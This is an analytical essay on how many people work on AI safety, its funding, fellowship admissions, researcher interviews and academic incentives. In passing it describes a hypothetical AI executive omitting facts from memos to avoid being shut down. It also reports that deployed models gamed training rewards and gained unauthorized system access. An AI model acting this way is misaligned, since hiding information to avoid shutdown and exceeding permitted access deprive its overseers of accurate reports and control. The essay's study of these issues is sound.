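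In 2022, the same author estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Based on those totals, technical staff grew by about 26% a year over the next three years and non-technical staff by 71%. But the newer lists include organisations that the older ones missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting.

### People the count misses

These lists can omit researchers who work on alignment full time in an ordinary computer science department or at a company with no safety team. They also overcount, because some of the policy institutes they include study many other questions about AI, but the omissions are probably larger.

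Many such people seem to exist, because most conference papers on safety have no confirmed link to a known safety organisation. The number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences also rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while technical staff at safety organisations, growing at 21% a year, would have increased by only 46%. To account for the rise on their own, those staff would each have had to publish about five times as much, which they probably did not.

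One reader of the post used the author's revisions to estimate how many people the count misses. In 2022, the author had put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50, but the 2025 post put it above 100. The reader suggested that if the present total is as incomplete as the earlier ones were, the true figure is 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author replied that some of the revision came from the change in how the post models growth, so this correction may be too large.

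*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. It says 1,100 may be too low because that figure covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment alone is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Both estimates are informed guesses from closely connected sources. Todd relies on his knowledge of the organisations, and 80,000 Hours doesn't explain its calculation.

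In January 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, according to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*. It thought another 800 worked in supporting roles. Someone could therefore report either 400 or 1,200 people for that month, depending on whether they include the supporting roles.

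### Safety's share of AI researchers

Calculating the share of AI researchers who work on safety requires the total number of AI researchers, which depends even more on the definition than the safety headcount does. A strict definition includes only people who publish at leading venues. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six such venues to take its 2024 survey. The 604 technical safety staff equal 3% of that number, although many of them don't publish at those venues.

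CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, uses a much wider definition. It counts anyone whose job requires specialist knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. CSET trained a classifier to find these roles in job adverts, then used employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States held them in March 2026. These people design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI, and many do no research.

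We can make a rough estimate between these two from American government data. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys companies about their research and development (R&D). Its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* lists 1.3 million full-time-equivalent researchers in all subjects in 2023. About 9% of the R&D that these companies carried out in the country was on AI. If the same share of their researchers worked on AI, that would be about 117,000 people. The true number is probably lower, because so much of the spending on AI research goes to computing.

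The table compares the 604 technical staff with each total, then does the same with twice as many, the top of the reader's estimate.

| Total | Whom it covers | Share with 604 safety staff | Share with 1,208 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,874 | Authors at six leading venues, 2023 | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| 117,000 | AI researchers at US companies, 2023 (rough estimate) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 519,000 | People who develop AI systems in the US, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

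The last two rows compare safety staff worldwide with an American total, so using a worldwide total would make the shares smaller. The top row matches the surveys best because it uses the same group of researchers. A share of 3% to 6% is also close to safety's share of recent conference papers, but the figures are so rough that this may be a coincidence.

Dividing 3,000 people (one reading of "a few thousand") by 19,874 gives 15%, but the 3,000 includes people in policy and other jobs, who would never be counted in the 19,874. For the same reason, the 1,100 is a poor figure to compare with any count of researchers.

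### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and recruiting people. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

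A grant can take years to spend. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. These commitments total $138 million, but if both organisations spend the money evenly, they will spend about $58 million a year between them. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research and has yet to hire most of the people who would spend it.

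For other private funders, the best overview is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which relies on public information and often on guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own announcement |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice its total for the first half of the year |
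| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | A planned range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Not stated |

These figures add up to about $535 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. The bulletin estimated Coefficient Giving's $400 million by adding up public grants from two of its funds, and some of those grants may be for policy work. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million lowers the 2025 total to about $486 million. The totals may also count some money twice, because Longview mainly advises other donors and funders sometimes give to one another.

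The total for 2026 is much less certain. Longview's figure is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't said how much of its planned $1 billion in grants will go to safety. The foundation puts AI safety under "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants are the closest thing in the list to company funding.

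These foundation totals exclude government money, so total outside funding is higher. Governments employ safety researchers directly, at bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and fund others through research councils.

Much of the foundation money doesn't pay for research. Coefficient Giving's total includes training and recruitment. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support liability laws and limits on AI development as well as technical safeguards. Few funders publish separate totals for research and policy, so we can't calculate how much went to each.

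The money is probably growing faster than the number of people. Dividing $486 million by 1,100 people gives about $440,000 each for 2025, and companies or governments already pay many of those people. If the number of people doubled in 2026, $1.8 billion would still be about $800,000 each. Computing costs and grants for later years explain some of these high figures, and the headcount is probably too low. But new organisations probably can't hire fast enough to spend most of the 2026 money that year.

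### Comparing safety funding with spending on AI

NCSES gives the best total for AI research spending, though only for companies in the United States. In 2023, these companies spent $62.4 billion of their own money on AI R&D that they carried out there, and did another $2.4 billion of R&D that others paid for. More than half of each estimate comes from filling in missing answers and adjusting for companies that didn't respond, so both could be off by billions of dollars.

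The roughly $486 million that the main foundations gave in 2025 equals about 0.8% of the $62.4 billion. But the $62.4 billion is from 2023, and AI spending was rising fast. Companies with at least ten employees funded $29 billion of AI R&D in 2021, according to NCSES. If spending had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached about $134 billion in 2025, and the foundations' giving would equal about 0.4% of that.

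That figure leaves out whatever companies spend on their own safety research, so it isn't safety's share of AI research spending. If 2% of the $62.4 billion went to safety, that would be about $1.2 billion, more than twice what the foundations gave in 2025.

For comparison, TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. These figures are not official. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) gives a similar figure for 2025. It attributes the figure to an independent journalist, whose numbers unnamed people confirmed to the *Financial Times*.

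Coefficient Giving's commitments equaled 2.2% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 and 1.8% in 2025. The commitments doubled, but OpenAI's spending grew faster. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI would spend $351 million on R&D in about a week.

Other popular comparisons use technology companies' investment in data centres. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' planned capital spending for the year. The $486 million from foundations is less than 0.1% of that total. But capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for several years, and much of the computing power serves customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Treating the whole $725 billion as research into more powerful AI therefore makes safety look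 far smaller than it is.

A company's total computing budget is a better comparison, but it has the same fault. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Some of that money will pay for running ChatGPT rather than training new models.

Safety funding can also look too large if it is compared only with the cost of final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Coefficient Giving's $168 million that year was equal to a third of the cost of those training runs, but only 3% of the cost of all the R&D computing.

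The same estimate shows why a ratio of money can't be used as a ratio of people. If $5 billion of OpenAI's $7.81 billion went on computing, only $2.81 billion was left for salaries and everything else. Many safety organisations train no large models and spend most of their money on people, so a dollar of safety funding may pay for more researchers than a dollar of OpenAI's budget. This weakens Olson's (2026) comparison in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, where she calls investment in safety jobs a "rounding error" next to all the money spent on more powerful systems.

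Trends are a little easier to compare than levels. Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to roughly triple in 2026, the same increase as in OpenAI's computing budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's computing is growing fourfold a year. So even in a year of record grants, the largest safety funder is only keeping pace with one leading company and may be falling behind another.

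### Are willing people turned away?

Many people who want to work on AI safety start with a research fellowship, a training programme in which an experienced researcher supervises them for a few months. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the applicants to the summer 2026 programme.

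| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a basic screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Scored high enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The largest cut, of 1,187 people, came after the basic screening. MATS says it used the scores to reduce the pool to a size the mentors could review, so some of those people might have done well if there had been more mentors. Mentors reviewed and turned down a further 615 people, but we can't tell how many they thought unsuitable and how many they had no room for.

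The scoring also made entry harder for people from other subjects. For applicants in empirical research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from programming, machine learning and mathematics, and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. A research score of 80 would therefore add 40 points to the total with directly relevant experience, 34 with adjacent experience and 24 with distant experience. This is a reasonable way to find people who can contribute quickly, but it disadvantages capable researchers who want to change fields.

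Like MATS, other AI safety fellowships, courses and projects get far more applicants than they can accept, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. Adding up rejections across programmes would overcount the people rejected, because many apply to several. Some fellowships have also accepted fewer people than they had room for, so a shortage of places isn't the only reason for rejection.

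MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Some of them would have found safety jobs without the programme, because it picks people who are already committed to the subject. Less selective programmes may have worse results.

Jobs in the field could get harder to find. Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical safety fellowships in 2026, more than three times the 604 full-time equivalents at the organisations in the 2025 count. If only half of them looked for permanent work in the field, those organisations would have to more than double in size to employ them all. Otherwise, many would need to find places in universities, companies and government.

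Yet Coefficient Giving believes that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that its own main limit is a shortage of staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff explains that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving still expects to reject many good proposals in order to fund its highest priorities.

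Both complaints can be true because they concern different people. Most fellows are early in their careers and need supervision, while organisations are short of experienced researchers who can work independently and supervise others. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so it can't double its places without finding many more mentors. More money won't quickly produce experienced researchers. Some experienced researchers could move from other parts of AI, but the fellowship figures don't show whether they want to, because most applicants are early in their careers.

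## What researchers say when asked to do it themselves

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The other five came from recommendations.

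Gates invited researchers at random, but recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, mostly friendly people who had time to spare and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so an interest in safety probably had little effect on who took part. But people who agree to help a stranger may also be more willing than most to say they would consider a new subject.

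The interviewees were mostly young academics. Their median age was about 30, and 38 of them were PhD students. Some worked at the edges of AI, such as the computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022).

### What Gates asked

Gates presented two arguments for worrying about very capable AI and asked each person what they thought of them. The first was that such systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. Gates illustrated both with an AI chief executive. Because its plans fail whenever people shut it down, it might leave awkward facts out of the one-page memo they read before approving its decisions.

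An assistant read the transcripts and labelled the answers. Gates corrected some of the labels, but nobody checked them all systematically. The labels also favoured acceptance, because anyone who ever called an argument valid counted as accepting it. By that standard, 55 of the 95 people with a recorded view accepted the first argument, but at least 18 of the 55 also called it invalid at some point.

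Gates also asked some people what they would like their colleagues to believe about AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety.

### How many were interested

Gates asked about alignment work in several ways, from "Would you work on AI alignment research?" to what would motivate someone to do it. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested.

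But Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought very capable AI would never exist, because the question might frustrate them. This made the data uneven, as the table shows. The counts come from the percentages in the published analysis, and the "no clear answer" column includes four unclear answers.

| View of the first argument | No clear answer | Not interested | Potentially interested | Already working on alignment | Total |
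|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it at some point | 18 | 25 | 9 | 3 | 55 |
| Never accepted it | 27 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| No recorded view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All interviewees | 46 | 35 | 13 | 3 | 97 |

About two-thirds of the people who never accepted the argument have no clear answer, compared with a third of those who did. The share of all interviewees interested would be 13% if none of the 42 people without any recorded answer would have been interested, and 24% if they were as interested as the others. The true figure is probably between the two.

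The sceptics who answered were about as interested as the researchers who accepted the argument. Four of those 13 sceptics were potentially interested, compared with nine of the 37 who accepted the argument, or 12 including the three already working on alignment. The other sceptics might have answered differently, because Gates probably put the question to those who seemed most open to it.

The "not interested" column also includes some people who do safety research, broadly defined. At least five of the 35 said they already worked on safety, but they meant subjects such as robustness or fairness, and the analysis counted only work aimed at advanced AI.

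Even 24% is far below the roughly 70% of researchers who say in surveys that society should give safety research more priority.

### The reasons they gave

Almost all of the 13 potentially interested people said they would first need to learn more about alignment, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Gates came to think that many interviewees had understood the question as whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project close to their existing research, which is a much smaller step than changing fields. Even so, a general argument about danger doesn't give a specialist in image compression, for example, a specific project to work on.

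People who weren't interested often said the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests or skills, or because their job didn't allow it. Some felt too far from the forefront of the field to contribute.

Others wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. One anonymous researcher in Gates's transcripts saw GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a collection of many personalities. If one wanted to do harm, the researcher asked, how much would the others interfere with its ability to make and carry out plans? This doubt is reasonable for GPT-3 but weaker for later systems if developers succeed in making them more consistent.

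Many also assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general would introduce safeguards before anything got out of control. Some thought developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, since a system that doesn't do what people want is a bad product. Seventeen people were more worried about the misuse of AI than about misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

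People gave these reasons to an interviewer, and their actual motives may have been different. Someone who says "I have other priorities" may have carefully judged that another problem matters more, but may also be acting out of habit or a reluctance to become a beginner again.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, said he was worried that increasingly powerful machines could run out of control (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). But he was working on methods that he expected to improve simulations of things like the weather. He called this choice "almost a lifestyle issue", because the area was fun, the technical problems were within his reach, and it didn't require engineering on the scale of OpenAI or DeepMind.

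When Gates asked what motivated him, Duvenaud said that people don't see their own motivations very clearly, and that his main one was probably status. He also thought that many academics chose their niche for flimsy reasons and then made up a story to justify it, and he suspected he might still be doing this himself. If he is right, the reasons researchers give are a better guide to what they find respectable to say than to what would make them switch to safety research.

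Duvenaud described himself as a "hanger-on" in the AI safety world, drawn to it partly by the people. He later co-wrote *Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how small advances in AI could add up to an existential risk. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers may join a field as much because they admire the people in it as because they accept its arguments.

### Who was more likely to be interested

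In a companion analysis, few of the researchers' characteristics predicted interest in alignment. Age made no clear difference, and neither did the h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Academics were slightly more interested than people in industry.

Of the people who had heard of AI safety, 37% were interested in alignment or already working on it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't, though that group had only ten people. The gap was smaller between people who had heard of *alignment* (36%) and those who hadn't (27%).

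Expecting very capable AI to arrive soon seemed to matter more to people's interest in alignment work. Interest was highest among those who expected it within 50 years, and nobody who thought it would never arrive was interested. Gates concluded that believing it will happen is roughly a prerequisite for worrying about its risks. That is plausible, but only five of the 21 people who thought it would never arrive gave a clear answer about alignment work. Even if a quarter of such people were interested, a group of five would include no one interested about 24% of the time.

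The results for research fields are weaker still. Working on natural language processing had a correlation of only 0.28 with interest in alignment when fields were taken from people's websites and Google Scholar profiles. Among the fields people named in the interviews, computer systems had the strongest correlation, at 0.27. Both results come from 51 people.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Using the fields people named themselves, the analysis tested about 370 pairs of characteristics and answers for correlation. It found 17 correlations that would each arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 18. Using the fields from online profiles, it found 26, where chance would again produce about 18.

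A few of the stronger correlations are probably real, but they concern other things. For example, people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both of Gates's arguments (a correlation of 0.37). Accepting the arguments had little connection with wanting to work on alignment, so persuading more researchers that the risk is real might not bring many of them into the field.

### Five to six months later

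At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These figures are surprisingly high for a single conversation of 40 to 60 minutes. But the question didn't ask how people's beliefs had changed, so a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the rest. Some sceptics may have become more worried, and others may only have found the discussion interesting.

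There was also no comparison group, and the person asking was the interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the conversations to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are to new ideas, and says that being noticeably friendly probably helped. That friendliness may also have made people more likely to tell Gates that the interview was worthwhile.

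None of the 12 people who did something new at work had said they were interested in alignment. Eleven of the 13 potentially interested people answered whether they had done something new, and all said no. Seven of the 28 people who had said they were not interested had done something new. At the same rate, we would expect about three people in the interested group to have done so.

The groups are too small to show that interest makes action less likely. One possible explanation is that the "not interested" group included people already working on robustness or fairness, who could easily adjust a project. Still, the result is a reason not to use expressions of interest to predict who will switch.

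### What has changed since 2022

Gates interviewed the researchers several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, 76% of them had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Both figures would almost certainly be higher now.

The request for examples in existing systems is now a much weaker objection. By 2026, Anthropic had reported that its models had gamed their training rewards and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Such failures happen, though a researcher can still doubt that they will lead to a catastrophe.

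The lack of a concrete research question is also a weaker reason not to work on safety than it was. In 2022, safety made up about 1% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences, so a newcomer had few recent examples to build on. By 2025, there were hundreds of new safety papers a year. Someone who works on language models can now fairly easily find a safety problem close to their own work, though this may be harder for someone in robotics or optimization theory.

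The belief that others are handling the problem has become harder to judge. Companies and governments employ more safety staff than they did in 2022, which makes the belief more reasonable. But the unauthorized access happened at a company that puts unusual emphasis on safety, so employing safety staff doesn't mean the problem is under control.

Later events have weakened the other reasons less. A researcher who has spent ten years on computer vision still has skills, students and grants in that field. Training programmes may even make switching harder. MATS, for example, gives applicants less credit for research experience in distant subjects.

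### Barriers inside the field

Even people who work on AI safety and ethics don't always do the research they think is valuable. *Studying People to Study AI* asked them about research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. It recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all wanted to do more of this research than they were doing.

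Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and difficulty finding participants 1.8. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.6 overall, 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.9 among sociotechnical researchers, who are more used to studying people.

The difference in cost can be large. One researcher interviewed had a fully developed proposal for a study that would have cost about $300,000, but lost a major grant and couldn't carry it out. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and described a colleague who ran large studies with human participants and wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work on a benchmark can produce a good result.

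Effects on careers and publication averaged only about 1 in the survey, but some interviewees described them as serious. One PhD student had a supervisor who mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores and build more general AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they thought important while making the work look like an ordinary AI PhD.

The people who agreed to an interview probably already liked this kind of research, so their accounts may understate how many researchers avoid it because they see little value in it. But their difficulties with time, money and supervisors show that wanting to do a particular kind of research is often not enough.

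## Academic careers, funding and computing power

Researchers who move into safety bear most of the disadvantages themselves. They may publish less while they learn the subject, and future employers may value their old specialism more. But if their research makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who never changed subject. The result could be what economists call a collective-action problem, in which a whole field wants more safety research but each member leaves it to somebody else.

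### How everyone can want more and do none

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Each one who switches to safety benefits every researcher in the field, including themselves, by 1 point, but loses 10 points in career prospects.

| Number of others who switch | Payoff for staying | Payoff for switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 50 | 50 | 41 |
| 99 | 99 | 90 |

Each researcher gets 9 points more by staying than by switching, whatever the others do. If researchers consider only their own scores, they all stay and get 0, although they would each get 90 if they all switched. All 100 could honestly say in a survey that they want more safety research, even though none of them would be doing it.

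This result depends on how much people care about others. With these numbers, someone who values each colleague's benefit more than one-eleventh as much as their own would switch. The explanation is therefore most convincing if switching would greatly harm their career, or if people doubt that one more researcher would achieve much.

Moving into safety research is easier for people whose existing work is close to it. If it became easier for everyone, safety research could grow quickly without any change in opinion. Something like this may have happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when support for more safety research barely changed but safety's share of papers at the three machine learning conferences nearly tripled. Many other things changed between those years, so this evidence is only suggestive.

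If doing safety research hurts academics' careers, the harm should show up in their citations, accepted papers, jobs and grants.

### Citations

ETO found that AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. This is evidence against a simple citation penalty for safety research, although averages can be misleading.

A small share of safety articles attracts most of the citations. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with American authors average 48 citations. The articles ETO lists as highly cited, apparently the top tenth for each year, make up 14% of these safety articles but receive about 68% of their citations. The other 86% average about 18 citations each. Citations are probably just as uneven across AI articles in general, so this doesn't explain safety's lead, but a student who picks a safety topic shouldn't expect 28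 citations.

The mix of countries probably explains only part of safety's lead in citations. Americans contribute to 21% of safety articles but only about 14% of all AI articles, and their safety articles attract more citations than those by Chinese authors (36 on average) or Indian authors (13). Safety articles from these three countries average about 40 citations. If their mix of countries matched that of AI articles in general, they would average about 35, or 14% fewer. Safety's overall average would have to fall by much more, 43%, to match AI's.

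Differences between subfields could completely hide a citation penalty for safety articles. In this invented example, safety articles receive fewer citations on average than other articles in both subfields, but their overall average is much higher because most of them are in the more cited subfield.

| | Machine learning methods | Applied work | Average for all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 30 citations (90% of articles) | 10 citations (10% of articles) | 28 |
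| Other AI articles | 32 citations (20% of articles) | 12 citations (80% of articles) | 16 |

ETO's total for AI includes a lot of applied work, so the real figures could contain a similar effect.

Citations may also depend on who writes the article. Safety articles with authors at Microsoft average about 100 citations, twice the American average. Prominent researchers at large companies may attract readers whatever they write about, which a new PhD student can't expect. A fairer test would compare safety articles with other articles by the same authors in the same subfield and year. ETO's figures make a large citation penalty unlikely for safety in the broad sense, but they provide little evidence about small, specialised areas within it.

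### Acceptance at conferences

Reviewers could also be harder on safety papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. The average acceptance rate was 30.4%, and rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images.

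Acceptance rates varied by topic even among papers with the same average reviewer score. For papers from 2026 with scores of about 5, the rates for a typical pair of topics differed by 6 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the decisions were unfair, because reviewers in different areas may use the scale differently.

In 2026, ICLR accepted 32.5% of papers on ten emerging topics, compared with 24.6% on ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. The gap was about 8 percentage points, down from 13 in 2025.

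Safety as a whole doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' definition of an emerging topic, which allows no more than five papers in 2023. Some newer areas of safety research, such as deception by models, might have benefited in the same way. The topic closest to safety among their ten is hallucination mitigation, which tries to stop models from making things up and counts as safety only under a broad definition. ICLR accepted 41% of the 39 papers on it in 2025, above the conference average of 32%. In 2026, it accepted 29% of 108, almost exactly that year's average.

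An older figure, from ICLR 2024, is less encouraging. Reviewers accepted 30% of papers in the area called societal considerations, compared with 32% in robotics and 50% in learning theory, according to *From Replication to Redesign* (2025). Xu and colleagues also found a low acceptance rate for this area but warned that its label was ambiguous.

Easier acceptance probably can't explain most of the recent growth in safety's share of accepted papers, though these figures don't show whether reviewers favour or penalize safety. That share rose about 5.5 times at the three machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2026, while the highest acceptance rate that Xu and colleagues report for any topic is 2.5 times the lowest. Unless reviewers' treatment of safety changed far more than that, researchers must have submitted many more safety papers.

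### Jobs and grants

Working on safety could hurt a researcher's chances of being hired even if safety papers do well. Hiring committees consider publications and citations, but departments also hire by specialism. A department that needs someone to teach computer vision may turn down an excellent safety researcher. Students also have to guess what departments will want years later, since someone who began a PhD in 2023 might not apply for faculty posts until 2028. To measure this effect, a study would need to follow PhD graduates with similar publication records, some in safety and some in other subjects, and compare the jobs they get.

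Foundations seem to favour safety in their grants. About 5% of the safety papers at the three machine learning conferences credit Coefficient Giving, while only about 18 papers credit the next two philanthropic funders combined. For comparison, Hao, Huang and colleagues collected papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Of the 6,517 from 2022 to 2024, 102 (1.6%) credited any philanthropic foundation.

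The comparison is rough, because the two studies searched for funders in different ways and only 15% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection gave usable funding details. Of those that did, about 85% credited a government. Foundations' enthusiasm for safety research may therefore do little for an academic who depends on a government research council. A better test of the grants explanation would compare the success rates of safety proposals and other AI proposals at those councils.

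### Who writes the new safety papers

At the three machine learning conferences, the number of safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder rose from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026. The number without such a link rose from four to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the total growth in safety papers.

The search missed an estimated 10% of links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 150 only to about 167. It could also miss new organisations because it relied on a fixed list, though the list included the large companies as well as specialist groups. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers from all years, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Most of the growth seems to come from people supported by neither these companies nor the main safety funders.

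Hundreds of safety papers a year come from people with no special support, which would be surprising if safety research still damaged ordinary academic careers. This is evidence against the incentives explanation, at least for 2026. The explanation fits 2019 much better, when only four safety papers came from outside the known organisations and a researcher who chose the subject had few colleagues to cite their work or review it knowledgeably.

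Researchers can follow a fashion without changing their work very much. Someone who used to attack image classifiers might now attack language models with similar methods. Under a narrow definition of safety, their work moves from reliability to safety. This is a real change, since a language model can do more harm than most image classifiers. A team that adds a sentence about alignment to the abstract of a paper it would have written anyway has changed only the label. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts may count both as new safety research.

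Much of the growth in safety research could have come from researchers moving to language models, with a minority of them choosing safety questions. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of papers at eight conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) reports that about 40% of papers at NeurIPS 2025 used large language models. If 6% of that year's papers were about safety and all of those used language models, then about one in seven papers that used language models was about safety.

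It is less clear how much of the growth is relabelling. Xu and colleagues say that researchers already choose area labels to improve their chances of acceptance, but they don't measure how often this happens with safety papers. Many safety abstracts describe no harm. We would expect this from relabelled work, but it is also normal for basic interpretability research. To find out, people would need to read a sample of full papers and judge whether the experiments would have been different without the safety motive.

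*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post by a former quantitative trader, describes a database of almost 4,000 papers and argues that most are not substantive, because academics write novel papers to gain citations and good jobs rather than to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This is the impression of someone new to the field. The post offers no evidence about the academics' motives, and a paper written to get a job can also be useful.

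Yet if the sceptic is even partly right, incentives no longer explain why so few academics write about safety, though they may help explain which safety subjects academics choose. Across all years, only nine of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences were about controlling untrustworthy models, and five were about model organisms.

### Computing power

Researchers who want to work on safety might also lack the computing power. The most capable AI systems worry people most, and few universities can afford to build anything similar. But the shortage affects other AI research too, so it can explain a low share for safety only if it stops a larger proportion of safety projects than of other projects.

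Suppose academics want to do 100 safety projects and 900 others. If a lack of computing power stops 40% of each, they complete 60 safety projects and 540 others, and safety's share is still 10%. If it stops 70% of the safety projects but only 40% of the others, the share falls to about 5%.

Concern about unequal access to computing power predates ChatGPT. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that large technology companies and elite universities had taken a growing part in AI research since 2012, and called the gap between large companies and non-elite universities the "compute divide".

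*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of the most computationally demanding models built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as the hardware other teams reported.

Researchers did not always see a lack of computing power as their main problem. In 2022, Georgetown's CSET surveyed American AI researchers and received 533 full or partial responses. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% considered specialised knowledge or talent very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first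 buy computing power. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing power. According to CSET, those who used the most were the most worried about getting more.

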